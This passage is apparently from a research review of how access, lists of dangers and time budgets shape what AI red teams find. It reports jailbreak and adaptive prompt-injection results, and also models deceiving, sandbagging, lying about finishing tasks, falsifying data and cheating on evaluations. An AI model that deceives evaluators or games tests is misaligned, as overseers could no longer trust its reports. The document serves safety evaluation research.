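If anyone can download a model's weights, knowledge that testers restore is a danger in itself, because any user could restore it too. With a closed model, customers who can only send prompts may never reach that knowledge. The risk is then that someone steals the weights or finds a prompt that nobody has thought of yet. Che and colleagues found some support for using tampering to assess the risk from undiscovered prompts, since several kinds of tampering tended to succeed on the same models as prompting did. But all of their models descend from a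 single small one, and others may respond differently.

Deeper access does not guarantee success. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) report that testers looking for models that hid their abilities classified one of five models correctly, and two of five after receiving deeper access and more time.

### Source code and running software

The same question arose earlier in software security, where testers can attack a running program from outside or inspect its source code. *Exploring the Relationship Between Web Application Development Tools and Security* (Finifter and Wagner, 2011) compared the two methods on nine versions of a small web application, each built by a different professional team. One of the researchers spent a total of about 26 hours reviewing the source code, and an automated black-box tool attacked the running versions.

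The reviewer and the tool together found 91 flaws. The reviewer found 71 and the tool found 39, with only 19 in common. Of those 19, 18 were in one badly protected version. In the other eight versions, they found 58 flaws, only one of which both found.

Some of the difference follows directly from access. Several versions stored passwords insecurely, and only the reviewer reported this, because the flaw is visible in the code but usually not to an outside tester. But even with access to the code, the reviewer missed 20 flaws that the tool found. Eight resembled flaws that the reviewer had caught elsewhere in the same version, so they were probably oversights. Another eight were in code from third-party frameworks, which was outside the review's scope. For the remaining four, the reviewer may have lacked the necessary knowledge.

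Elder, Zahan and colleagues made a similar comparison in *Do I really need all this work to find vulnerabilities?* (2022), using OpenMRS, a medical records system with almost four million lines of code. Reading all of it was impractical, so they used their source-code access to run two automated scanners. The other three techniques tested the system from outside. In exploratory testing, 62 students followed their own ideas and three researchers reviewed their findings. In systematic testing, testers followed a written list of test cases. The hourly rates come from a separate exercise with student teams.

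| Technique | Uses source code | Flaws found | More severe flaws | Found by no other technique | Flaws per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploratory manual testing | No | 185 | 165 | 157 | 2.22 |
| Systematic manual testing | No | 37 | 32 | 11 | 0.69 |
| Automated testing from outside | No | 23 | 17 | 13 | 0.55 |
| Automated source-code scanning | Yes | 823 | 142 | 822 | 1.17 |

The scanners found by far the most flaws, but people testing from outside found more of the severe ones. Other techniques found only one of the 823 flaws the scanners found. Exploratory testers found 119 of the 150 severe injection flaws, which let an attacker insert commands or scripts into the system, while the scanners found 24. The scanners found none of the 12 failures in security logging.

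Access does not explain the whole gap. The two scanners had identical access but shared only 10 findings, so different methods can produce nearly separate lists. The counting rules also exaggerate the gap. The scanners listed 233 places where the code did not restrict incoming requests enough, whereas the outside tools recorded a similar missing protection once, for the whole application.

Neither experiment isolates the effect of access, because both also varied whether a person or a program did the testing. Finifter and Wagner compared a person who had the code with a program that did not, and Elder and colleagues compared programs that had the code with people who mostly worked without it. In both, people did better at finding certain serious flaws, such as ways around the login and permission checks in the first study and injection flaws in the second. A cleaner test would give people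 of similar skill the same number of hours and give only half of them the source code.

### When access changes the findings

The results of AuditBench and of the experiments by Che and colleagues seem to conflict because the testers had different tasks. Che and colleagues knew which knowledge they were looking for and had a test that measured it. The AuditBench investigator had to guess an unknown behaviour from an enormous range of possibilities. Further training works well for the first task but poorly for the second, because it can alter the behaviour that the tester wants to observe.

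Deeper access changes what testers find when a failure leaves little or no trace in the material they already have, as with suppressed knowledge, insecure password storage or a false explanation of a decision. More prompting of the same kind adds little in these cases, just as more single-turn chat could not reveal the imaginary assistant's failures that appeared only with long conversations or documents. When the behaviour shows in the model's ordinary answers, its internal states mostly give testers the same information in a form that is harder to read.

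The kind of access a red team needs also depends on what it is looking for. A team looking for a dangerous capability that training may have suppressed loses a great deal if its terms exclude fine-tuning, which Charnock and colleagues class as grey-box access. A team looking for odd behaviour in conversation would probably gain more from automated prompting and control over the raw text than from reading activations with today's tools. Neither team needs full white-box access, but a contract that offers only a chat window would rule out both teams' methods.

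That advice is based on planted failures, which may differ from those that arise by accident. Brief training on one narrow behaviour can leave unusually easy-to-read traces in the activations. In an earlier draft by Cywiński and colleagues, white-box tools looked unrealistically effective at finding the secret word until the team mixed unrelated conversations into the training data. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that the AuditBench models may be easier to audit for the same reason, and that behaviours that emerge in ordinary training could be more diffuse.

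Planting a failure can also make it harder to find. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to Train Your Model Organism*, examined 80 of the Pando models and found that their training had damaged them. The models scored 86% as high as the original model on general conversation, and a judge could often tell their written reasoning from the original's. When Wang and colleagues retrained the models by a gentler method, the logit lens improved most on those that regained the most general ability. The damage may therefore explain some of the logit lens's poor results in Pando. In a separate set of 19 models, the logit lens again worked better on those that remained closer to the original.

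The two errors have opposite effects, so no simple correction can convert a success rate on planted failures into one for natural failures. Wang and colleagues recommend checking each model's general ability, reasoning and activations as well as the planted behaviour. By their count, most earlier studies, including that of Marks and colleagues, reported only some of these checks. They list AuditBench, by Sheshadri and colleagues, as measuring only the planted behaviour, but AuditBench also reports checks for unintended behaviours and for damage to instruction-following.

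The flaws in the software experiments, by contrast, were accidents that programmers made while building working applications, and nobody had trained the programs to hide them. Nobody knows how many flaws those applications contained, so the counts cannot show what share any technique missed. Researchers who plant failures know the total, but they can't be sure the same tools would find a failure that nobody planted.

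## Experiments that vary the list of dangers

Two red teams with the same access may look for different failures because they work from different lists of dangers. A list can remind testers of dangers they would have forgotten, but it can also make them less likely to think of dangers it leaves out. Psychologists measured the effect of an incomplete list long before anyone red-teamed a language model.

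In *Facts vs. Fears* (1980), Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein describe an experiment they had published two years earlier. They showed college students a fault tree for a car that won't start. A fault tree is a diagram that sorts the possible causes of a failure into branches. The full tree had six branches (battery, starting system, fuel, ignition, engine and mischief) and a seventh for "all other problems". The students estimated how many of every 100 starting failures belonged to each branch. Ninety-three students saw the full tree, 29 saw a tree without the starting system, ignition and mischief branches, and 26 saw a tree without the battery, fuel and engine branches.

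Cars still fail in the ways a deleted branch described, so that branch's share of failures should move to "all other problems". The students with the full tree put 39% of failures in the starting, ignition and mischief branches and 7.8% in "all other problems". Without those three branches, the 7.8% should have risen to about 47%, but it rose to only 14%. The researchers also tested professional mechanics, 13 with the full tree and 16 with the first shortened one.

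| Group and missing branches | "Other" with the full tree | "Other" with branches missing | What it should have been |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students: starting, ignition, mischief | 7.8% | 14.0% | 46.8% |
| Students: battery, fuel, engine | 7.8% | 22.7% | 61.1% |
| Mechanics: starting, ignition, mischief | 6.0% | 21.5% | 44.1% |

Participants had even read in the instructions that the categories "probably don't cover all possibilities". In a second study, people who saw a shortened tree also thought the overall chance of a car failing to start was lower.

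The mechanics, who averaged about 15 years of experience, moved about 41% of the missing share into "other", while the students with the same tree moved 16%. This suggests a larger difference than Slovic and colleagues describe, since they call the mechanics almost as insensitive to the omissions as the students. There were too few mechanics to be sure, but *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* also found that people who knew more about a subject were less biased by missing branches, though they still did not adjust fully.

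People may have sensible reasons for underestimating "other". *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees* (Russo and Kolzow, 1994) tested three explanations: omitted causes may not come to mind (availability), people may be unsure which branch covers a cause (ambiguity), or they may trust whoever drew the tree to have included the main causes (credibility). Red-teamers may place the same trust in a developer's list of dangers, which is reasonable only if its author knew where failures were likely.

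### Checklists for auditors and software designers

The students and mechanics only had to estimate how common various failures were. An auditor looking for fraud has to judge a particular company, often with a questionnaire of "red flags", or known warning signs. Pincus (1989) tested such a questionnaire in *The Efficacy of a Red Flag Questionnaire for Assessing the Possibility of Fraud*. Auditors who used it considered a wider and more uniform range of signs. But in the case where managers had committed fraud, the auditors without the questionnaire judged the risk better.

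One possible reason is that a long questionnaire collects many reassuring answers along with the few that matter. In *The impact of decision aid use on the dilution effect*, an experiment with senior auditors, Wood found that irrelevant information lowered estimates of fraud risk more among auditors who used a decision aid than among those who did not. A different kind of prompt helped in *The Effect of an Intentional Strategy and Forming Expectations*, where auditors identified more of the relevant fraud risks when they were made to connect the warning signs to the managers' goals. For a red team, that would mean asking what an attacker wants as well as which known attacks to try.

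Software designers use lists in threat modelling, which means working out, before a system is finished, how someone could misuse it. STRIDE, a method from Microsoft, has six categories of threat: impersonation, tampering, denying one's own actions, leaking information, making a service unavailable and gaining forbidden privileges. Analysts draw a diagram of how data moves through the system and check each part against a catalogue of specific threats.

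In *A descriptive study of Microsoft's threat modeling technique* (Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen, 2015), 57 master's students applied STRIDE to an online newspaper system over three successive years. In the first two years, ten teams found an average of 36% of the catalogued threats that applied. In the third year, four teams analysed a version with login and permission controls and found 31%. On average, the teams missed most of these threats even though the catalogue listed every one. Of the threats they reported, about 81% were correct in the first two years and 76% in the third.

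The teams seem to have been overwhelmed by the length of the lists, as they did not consistently miss the same threats. The section on making a service unavailable had up to 20 entries, and the teams missed almost three times as many threats there as they found. Results varied widely, with one team finding 53 threats and missing 2, and another finding 8 and missing 52. Teams that spent longer did not find more. The students rated the steps as easy or of normal difficulty and did not appear to realise how much they had missed.

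No team worked without the catalogue, so we cannot tell from these figures whether it helped or hindered. The figures also cover only threats in the catalogue, so a threat that Microsoft had left out could not count as a miss. But the third-year teams wrote security requirements both before and after using STRIDE. Beforehand, all four neglected how the system would verify its users' identities, although the assignment explicitly asked about it. Afterwards, they called for hard-to-guess passwords, encrypted transmission and time limits on sessions. They also considered how the system would prove its own identity to customers. Some of the improvement may come from returning to the problem, but a list should prevent this kind of neglect.

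### Structured instructions for AI red teams

In January 2024, Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues gave human red teamers at Google DeepMind a kind of list (*STAR*, 2024). A program wrote separate instructions for each conversation by combining up to five parameters: the safety rule to break, how aggressively to attack, the kind of use to imitate, a topic the tester chose, and, for hate speech or stereotypes, a demographic group to target. The 225 red teamers produced 8,360 conversations with one of the company's models.

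To see how the instructions affected coverage, the researchers compared samples of up to 4,000 conversations from four sources. Two were exercises with more open-ended instructions, one by Anthropic and one at the DEF CON hacker conference. Another was a set of real conversations in which users had flagged undesired behaviour. A clustering program sorted the conversations into 20 groups by similarity, and reviewers named the groups. The table shows the share of each sample that fell into each of seven groups.

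| Topic | STAR | Anthropic | DEF CON | Flagged by real users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender and race bias | 25% | 4% | 1% | 2% |
| Racism | 16% | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| Medicine and wellness | 14% | 4% | 4% | 4% |
| Help with malicious acts | 1% | 21% | 1% | under 1% |
| Passwords and account security | under 1% | under 1% | 12% | 3% |
| Advice and recommendations | 1% | 1% | under 1% | 30% |
| Software and image analysis | 0% | under 1% | under 1% | 13% |

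The STAR testers concentrated on the subjects in their instructions. Weidinger and colleagues point out that testers with more freedom concentrated on other subjects, such as malicious acts in Anthropic's exercise and private data at DEF CON, and their testing was no more evenly distributed. Dropping the list therefore did not remove the bias in what people tested.

All three exercises largely missed the subjects that real users flagged most often. Many of those complaints may have been about unhelpful answers rather than dangerous ones. STAR's testers could not upload files, which partly explains the zero for software and images. The clustering may also reflect differences in writing style. The exercises used different people, models and rules, so the table cannot isolate the effect of the instructions, and the researchers acknowledge that they made no controlled comparison.

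The results were hard to judge even with structured instructions. Raters reached an agreement score of 0.50, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, which the researchers consider comparable to earlier exercises. Raters disagreed, for example, about whether a fictional story containing harmful stereotypes broke the rules. Members of the targeted group judged that the model had broken the hate-speech rule in 50% of conversations, compared with 41% for other raters.

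### Changing only the instructions

Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, came closer to isolating the effect of the instructions by using an AI attacker. They first reviewed 228 exercises and methods, whose instructions ranged from a request to "make the AI behave badly" to detailed taxonomies of harm. They then rewrote each of five real sets of instructions for three areas of harm at three levels of detail. For physical harm, the broadest version named only that area, the next named loss of life, and the most specific also named instructions for making the poison ricin.

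This produced 45 sets of instructions. The same attacker wrote 100 prompts from each set and refined them by the same method against five models, making 22,500 attacks. Removing faulty responses left 20,812 to analyse. The table shows how often the attacks succeeded.

| Area of harm | Area only | Narrower category | One specific harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal autonomy | 19.2% | 18.9% | 15.3% |
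| Physical | 14.6% | 13.1% | 12.5% |
| Psychological | 20.7% | 16.0% | 22.7% |
| All three | 18.3% | 16.1% | 17.3% |

Greater detail in the instructions made attacks more successful only for psychological harm, and only at the most specific level. Elsewhere it made them less successful. The largest of the five models, GLM-5.2, gave harmful answers to 13.9% of attacks when the instructions named physical harm in general, but to only 5.3% when they named ricin. Feffer and colleagues attribute this to strong safeguards against well-known severe dangers, which broader requests could get past. Testers given a list of notorious dangers may therefore concentrate on the risks that the developer has already done the most to prevent.

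Most of these differences are only a few percentage points, and each area was represented by just one specific harm. Using a harm other than ricin might have changed the pattern. Naming a different area of harm changed the odds of success by a factor of about 1.24 on average, compared with about 1.31 for testing a different model, but those averages come from only three areas and five models.

Other parts of the instructions mattered too. Attacks succeeded 21.7% of the time when the original instructions included examples and 14.4% when they did not. They succeeded 15.1% of the time when the instructions defined harm explicitly and 18.7% when they did not. These comparisons are weaker because they are between different sets of original instructions, and the five sets also differed in many other ways. The main patterns reappeared when the researchers used a frontier model as the attacker and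 then as the target.

An attacker can have a high success rate but find few kinds of failure. In 100 attempts, an attacker that produces the same failure 30 times scores higher than one that produces 20 different failures once each. Every attacker in the experiment was also given a danger to look for, since even the broadest instructions specified an area of harm.

Giving the attacker an identity is another way to vary its search. *PersonaTeaming* (Deng, Jha and colleagues, 2026) began with an automated tester that rewrites prompts according to a grid of risk categories and attack styles, then added personas such as a political strategist or a yoga instructor. More attacks succeeded, and the prompts remained about as varied. The gain depended on the persona and how it was used. The earlier paper on the method, *PersonaTeaming* (2025), reported improvements of up to 144.1%, which would more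 than double the success rate.

Every version in the 2026 experiment started from the same selection of harmful prompts, so a persona could change how the attacker pursued a danger without adding dangers to the list. In a separate study by Deng and colleagues, 11 industry practitioners wrote their own personas and worked with AI suggestions, which led them to try attacks they would not have thought of on their own. They were more reluctant to escalate harmful content when they had written the persona in the first person.

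None of these studies had comparable groups of people work from a list, adopt a persona or search freely, and then counted the different kinds of failure each group found. That experiment would show more directly than success rates can how scope affects which risks are found.

### Ready-made scenarios and a distracted investigator

The AuditBench experiment, in which an AI investigator searched for planted behaviours, counted findings by kind. One of the investigator's tools was Petri, an automated auditor that turns short descriptions of a situation into conversations of several turns. Sheshadri and colleagues ran Petri's 106 default scenarios on each model and saved the 50 conversations that Petri rated most concerning or bizarre. The investigator could read these and also question the model in ordinary chat.

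With Petri's conversations, the investigator identified a tendency to defer to users in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 of 64 with chat alone. But it identified a planted concern for animal welfare in only 37 runs, down from 60. Its overall success rate fell slightly, to 30.9%, which obscures the large improvement on deference.

The improvement probably came from the length of the conversations. Deference can take several turns to appear, and the investigator's short exchanges showed it inconsistently. The scenarios explain some of the decline. They mostly offer a model opportunities for high-stakes sabotage, and a model that cares about animals may have no occasion to mention them while deciding whether to sabotage a company. Petri's ratings may have added to the decline, since a conversation with only a mild remark about animals is unlikely to rank among the 50 most alarming.

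But the investigator still had the chat access it had used to find the animal-welfare behaviour in 60 runs. The scenarios only diverted its attention, so it could still find an unlisted failure but was less likely to look for one. In the case of the office assistant without a mailbox, by contrast, the terms made a failure impossible to find.

More precise information about a danger can help, but it may not be enough. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) found that auditors using fixed techniques detected nothing when they did not know whom a model secretly served, and only a little when they knew.

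### The case for lists

One argument for lists is that they make red-team results easier to compare, somewhat like those of a benchmark. Weidinger and colleagues assigned combinations of race and gender at random, which let them show that their model was more likely to reproduce stereotypes about women of colour than about white men, although neither race nor gender alone made a significant difference. Testers who chose their own subjects might not have produced enough conversations about each combination to reveal this.

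However, teams can get very different results from the same list. The students using STRIDE had the same catalogue and training, yet one team found more than six times as many threats as another. Feffer and colleagues' results suggest that even the level of detail in the instructions can change a model's apparent failure rate. Feffer and colleagues argue that developers should publish the instructions with the results, or at least describe them where the exact wording would help attackers. Otherwise, readers cannot tell whether one model is safer than another or whether its testers received less effective instructions.

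The other argument for lists is that they prevent neglect. The third-year STRIDE teams thought about identity checks only after the catalogue prompted them, and an automated tester can work through a long catalogue without tiring. *AutoPI* (2026) describes one that tries every technique in a published taxonomy of prompt injection. It succeeded with more than 90% of the techniques, while none of the other automated testers compared succeeded with more than 65%. Success was measured against the same taxonomy, so the result shows that the tester covered the list thoroughly, but not how many techniques the taxonomy omits.

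A client can keep these benefits and still reserve part of the budget for testers who have not seen the list. If those testers report separately, the client can count how many of their findings the list would have missed. None of these experiments tried this arrangement, but it may sacrifice few other findings if the last attempts of the usual kind were adding little, as with the imaginary assistant. Deciding how much to reserve is harder, and anyone who decides after reading the list will probably reserve too little, just as the students and mechanics underestimated "all other problems".

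## Measurements of how time and effort change the findings

Testers can use extra time in a red-team engagement to make more attempts of the same kind, build a new test, or work out what a strange result means. Two 40-hour engagements can therefore produce very different reports.

### Hours to a first jailbreak

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) records how long its experts take to find a universal jailbreak, an attack that works across a range of malicious requests. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two leading systems released six months apart. On requests for help with biological misuse, an expert took 10 minutes to get past the first system's safeguards and more than seven hours to get past the second's, about 40 times as long. A red team limited to six hours would probably have found a jailbreak for the first system and reported none for the second.

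The two figures also measure different work. On the first system, the expert used a vulnerability that was already public, so the 10 minutes exclude the time someone else spent discovering it. On the second, the expert had to develop a new attack. A team that only replayed public attacks might have spent weeks on the second system without success.

Davies, who leads AISI's red team, also said in the talk *State of Jailbreaks* that one model took about five hours to break on biological misuse but only about 10 minutes on other kinds of harm. Davies added that, among recent models from different companies, some took about 30 minutes to break and others about five hours. A client who allots the same number of hours to every danger will therefore get much more reliable answers about some dangers than about others.

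In May 2026, The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* reported that the team had needed about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT. This figure does not belong in the earlier series on biological misuse, because the safeguards against hacking may be different. Davies calls hours "a pretty rough metric". The testers also keep improving, so seven hours of work by a better-equipped team represents more effort than seven hours did a year earlier. The count also stops at the first successful jailbreak, so it does not show how many others a longer search would have found.

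FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, measures effort in money. For *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), it ran the same automated attacks on four models and estimated what an attacker would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak. The estimate was $58 for Grok 4.5 and under $300 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one this way would cost more than $14,000. That figure is for an attacker with little expertise who recombines known methods. For some models, an expert who learned from earlier results could find about ten times as many universal jailbreaks.

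### Computing power as a time limit

When testers check whether a model could carry out a cyberattack, they let it try but cap the number of tokens it may use, which works like a time limit. If the cap is too low, the model fails at tasks it could have finished, and the test produces a false negative.

AISI and the security company Irregular tested models with much higher token limits than usual in *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, which AISI published in March 2026. When allowed up to 50 million tokens per attempt, models needed more than 10 million to solve about 8% of AISI's tasks. Each doubling of the token limit raised the success rate by roughly the same number of percentage points, similar to what Böhme and Falk found in fuzzing. The average attempt cost about $10 and none cost more than $60, but a reliable estimate requires paying for several attempts at each of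 many tasks.

A low token cap cuts off the longest tasks first. In *More compute, more capability*, AISI reports that the tokens a task requires increase roughly in line with the time a skilled person would need for it. One of AISI's cyber ranges (simulated networks for a model to attack) would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens. With a cap of 10 million, a hundred runs would probably all have failed. In this case the cap determines which kinds of capability testers can find, as well as how many.

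AISI also estimated the longest cyber task, measured in human working time, that a leading model completes 80% of the time. The estimate was about two hours with a budget of 2.5 million tokens and about 14 hours with 50 million. Newer models make better use of extra tokens, so the token budget also affects how fast AI seems to be improving. For models from the past year, the estimated trend was about 60% steeper at the higher budget.

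In a separate comparison of seven models on two cyber ranges, AISI found that going from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off. Changing the model made a larger difference. With 10 million tokens, GPT-4o, from August 2024, completed an average of 1.7 steps of a simulated attack on a company, while Opus 4.6, from February 2026, completed 9.8. Testing an early version of a model with many tokens may therefore reveal less than testing its successor with far fewer.

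Returns diminish because each doubling of the token budget adds about the same improvement, so each further gain takes twice as many tokens as the one before. AISI and Irregular also found that the cost per success first fell and then rose as they raised the token cap. Past a certain point, most of the extra tokens went to attempts in which the model had already made a fatal mistake or could not solve the problem. On HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, every model's score levelled off within its usual budget. AISI suggests that extra computing power helps most when a model can check its own work, for example by running code.

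Extra testing effort also stops producing new findings once a model passes the whole test. *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* (Kovacs, 2026) reported in December that GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra had beaten the most difficult cyber range AISI had built. To learn how much further such models can go, testers need a harder range, which takes time to build regardless of the token budget.

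AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* includes a rare measurement of how much such preparation helps. Over two weeks, AISI staff improved the instructions, tools and other software around one model, which raised its success rate on cyber tasks by nearly 10 percentage points. To reach a 25% success rate, the improved setup needed only about 13% of the tokens that the unimproved one used, a saving equivalent to almost three doublings of the token budget. The measurement covers only one model and one set of tasks, but it supports Charnock and colleagues' argument that evaluators need time to adapt their methods.

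### Fixed attacks, automated search and people

While the token experiments gave a model more time to attack, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) varied the effort put into attacking a model in *The Attacker Moves Second*. They studied 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The reported attack success rates were near zero for most of these, but the original tests had mostly used fixed sets of known attacks or automated methods not adapted to the defence. When Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to each defence, the attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12 defences.

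The prompt injection experiment compared one fixed attack with an automated search that used up to 800 queries per task and revised its attempts based on the results. The table shows the attack success rates for two models, first with no added defence and then with five of the defences.

| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed attack | Gemini 2.5 Pro, search | GPT-5 Mini, fixed attack | GPT-5 Mini, search |
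|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

The fixed attack never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini, even without a defence, so a developer who relied on that attack could have added any of the five defences and credited it with a perfect score.

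The search usually levelled off after 100 to 200 queries, well short of the query limit. Results varied a lot between runs, so Nasr and colleagues expect several independent searches to do better than one long one. In terms of the detection formula, a search that has settled on a poor idea has a low chance of success on each further attempt, and starting again may raise that chance.

They also held a contest with more than 500 human participants. In the 29 scenarios that both the participants and the search attempted, the search succeeded in 69%, and at least one participant succeeded in every one. This comparison favours the participants, because many of them could try each scenario while the search had only one run. If ten people each had an independent one-in-three chance, at least one would succeed 98% of the time. Only three participants attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded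 in 75%, and the other two did worse than the search. The benefit of hiring people may therefore come more from having many testers with different ideas than from the skill of a typical tester.

### What contests count

Gray Swan, an AI security company, runs much larger contests with AISI and the main AI developers. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports on one held in March and April 2025, and *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a later one.

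| | Spring 2025 contest | Later contest |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | Almost 2,000 | 464 |
| Attempts | About 1.8 million | 271,588 |
| Successful attacks | Over 62,000 | 8,648 |
| Successes per 100 attempts | 3.4 | 3.2 |
| Models | 22 | 13 |
| Prize money | $171,800 | $40,000 |

The similar success rates are probably a coincidence. The contests used different models and scenarios, and attackers in the later one usually had to hide the attack from the user as well.

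In the later contest, successes increased roughly in proportion to attempts for every model. The contest counted successful attacks, including many close variations on the same idea, so this need not contradict the finding that new discoveries take more and more effort. Participants made about 19,600 attempts on Gemini 2.5 Pro and succeeded 8.5% of the time, or nearly 1,700 times. They achieved all 37 of the contest's harmful actions, after which further attempts could add successes but no new harmful actions. Against Claude Opus 4.5, about 12,000 attempts achieved 13 of the 37, so a longer contest could still have revealed something new.

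New ideas also seem to have mattered more than the number of attempts. For several models, successes began to come faster somewhere between 4,000 and 9,000 attempts. Dziemian and colleagues suggest this may be when someone found an effective strategy and reused it. One participant produced 63 nearly identical attacks that worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. If the contest had ended before that person had the idea, all nine models would have looked safer.

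Replaying known attacks is a low-effort way to start an engagement. The organisers of the spring 2025 contest selected the strongest attacks and ran them on 19 models. With one query per scenario, the models broke their rules in 20% to 60% of scenarios. With ten queries, the rate was close to 100% for most models. The attacks also worked on two models that had not been in the contest.

Adding red-teamers becomes harder as AI systems grow more complex. *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) reports that participants in Gray Swan's first contest in 2024 broke some models within minutes and usually broke the best-defended ones within about a day. Attacking today's agents requires more technical skill, and Gray Swan's chief executive told Kahn that fewer people are now both able and willing to do it. In October 2026, the company offered $300,000 in prizes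 for its largest contest yet.

### What suffers when time runs short

The AI studies mostly show what testers gain from extra effort, while audit researchers have studied what happens when time is short. *The Effects of Time Pressure and Audit Program Structure on Audit Performance* (McDaniel, 1990) reports an experiment in which auditors under greater time pressure worked more efficiently but less effectively. Later experiments by Choo and by Glover suggested that moderate pressure can improve an auditor's judgement compared with low pressure.

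The difficulty of the work may explain part of this disagreement. In a field experiment with 63 accountants, *Time pressure, task complexity, and audit effectiveness* found that time pressure and complexity interacted to make audits less effective. Audit quality may also drop suddenly as time budgets tighten. *Auditor time budget pressure* (1996), a survey of practising auditors, found that harmful shortcuts became much more frequent as budgets neared what auditors considered impossible to meet.

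These results do not show which checks auditors drop first. It would be especially useful to know whether auditors keep the checks in areas where an error is most likely, which *The Effect of Risk Misstatement on the Propensity to Commit Reduced Audit Quality Acts* (Coram, Ng and Woodliff, 2004) examines. A red team could show its own choices by listing the tests it planned but did not run. If red teamers react as auditors do, a tight schedule will most harm complex work, such as designing a new test or interpreting an unexpected result.

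Interpreting results takes time because an apparent success or failure may not be real. In July 2026, AISI reported that it had found models cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. A model that cheats may get a high score without having the skill the test is supposed to measure. An automated attacker built by Nasr and colleagues also learned to raise its score by repeating a string of text, which revealed nothing useful about the defence. The researchers checked all their successful attacks by hand and used human judges when contestants appealed against the automatic scoring.

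Charnock and colleagues argue that more time would reduce false alarms as well as missed dangers, because evaluators could repeat tests and learn more about the context. That is plausible, but none of these studies gave evaluators different amounts of time to interpret the same test results. Researchers could give two groups of testers the same transcripts, one for an hour and the other for a week, and compare the failures each group reported.

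## What published tests of frontier models show

Researchers can give similar testers different terms in an experiment, but in real engagements with frontier models, the developer chooses the evaluator, schedule and access for its own reasons. It may allow more time for a model it is worried about, so a longer test may find more faults only because the model is riskier. Many terms are also unpublished. The published tests are most informative where several evaluators examined the same model under different terms, or where an evaluator explained what its terms prevented it from doing.

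The table lists eleven external tests from 2025 and 2026. The GPT-5.5 rows come from OpenAI's April 2026 system card for that model, and the GPT-5.6 Sol row comes from METR's June 2026 report. The other rows, except for two durations, come from *A Science of Scheming*, a page where Apollo Research lists its tests and findings. The two durations come from *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* by the blogger miclchen, who collected published testing periods with the help of Claude Opus 4.6 and spot-checked the results. SecureBio is a nonprofit that studies biological risks, and CAISI is the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

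| Evaluator and model | Time | Access | Subject | Main finding | Stated limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo, Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Not stated | Early version | Deception, sabotage | More strategic deception than any model Apollo had studied | Early version only |
| Apollo, Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) | Under a week | Pre-release version | Deception, hiding abilities | Deliberate underperformance | Model often suspected a test |
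| Apollo, Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Under 12 days | Two pre-release versions | Alignment | No formal assessment | New experiments would take too long |
| SecureBio, GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | 8 days | Two pre-release versions, content filters off | Biology | Beat human experts on knowledge tests | Many refusals; no systematic jailbreak testing |
| CAISI, GPT-5.5 | Not stated | Launch version and one with fewer refusals | Biology, hacking | No broad rise in biological capability | None stated |
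| Irregular, GPT-5.5 | Not stated | Not stated | Hacking | Solved 7 of 11 long scenarios; GPT-5.4 solved 5 | Skills may not carry over to real attacks |
| AISI, GPT-5.5 | 6 hours for the jailbreak; total not stated | Launch version and one with fewer refusals | Hacking, safeguards | Universal jailbreak | Could not verify final safeguards |
| Apollo, GPT-5.5 | Not stated | Near-final version, with reasoning | Deception, sabotage | Lied about finishing an impossible coding task in 29% of runs | Model often suspected a test |
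| METR, GPT-5.6 Sol (June 2026) | Not stated | Final version and one without safeguards, with reasoning | Length of software tasks | Between 11 and more than 270 hours | Cheating; OpenAI approved the text |
| Apollo, GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 3 days | Near-final version, with reasoning for 2 days | Deception, sabotage | Falsified data labels in 0.17% of runs | Too little time; model often suspected a test |
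| Apollo, Gemini 4 Argon (October 2026) | Not stated | With reasoning | Covert actions, sabotage | Much less misbehaviour than earlier models | Model often suspected a test |

Of the 15 tests that Apollo Research lists for these two years, only the entry for GPT-6 Astra gives a length. miclchen found that METR's evaluation of GPT-5 had the longest access of the recent tests whose length is public. It took three weeks, or about 15 working days, which is less than the 20 that Charnock and colleagues set for their lowest access level. AISI had eight days to test Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025 and three working days to test Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026.

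These figures are hard to compare. OpenAI said METR worked on o3 and o4-mini for 15 days, while METR said three weeks. The two figures agree only if OpenAI counted working days. An evaluator that receives a model a week before launch may also have much less than a week to test it.

### Five evaluators and one model

OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 describes tests by five outside organisations. SecureBio and CAISI both tested what the model could do in biology, but they received different versions. OpenAI turned off its content filters for SecureBio, yet the model still refused many requests, which limited what SecureBio could conclude from one of its longer practical tests. CAISI also had a version that refused less often. The card mentions no such version for SecureBio.

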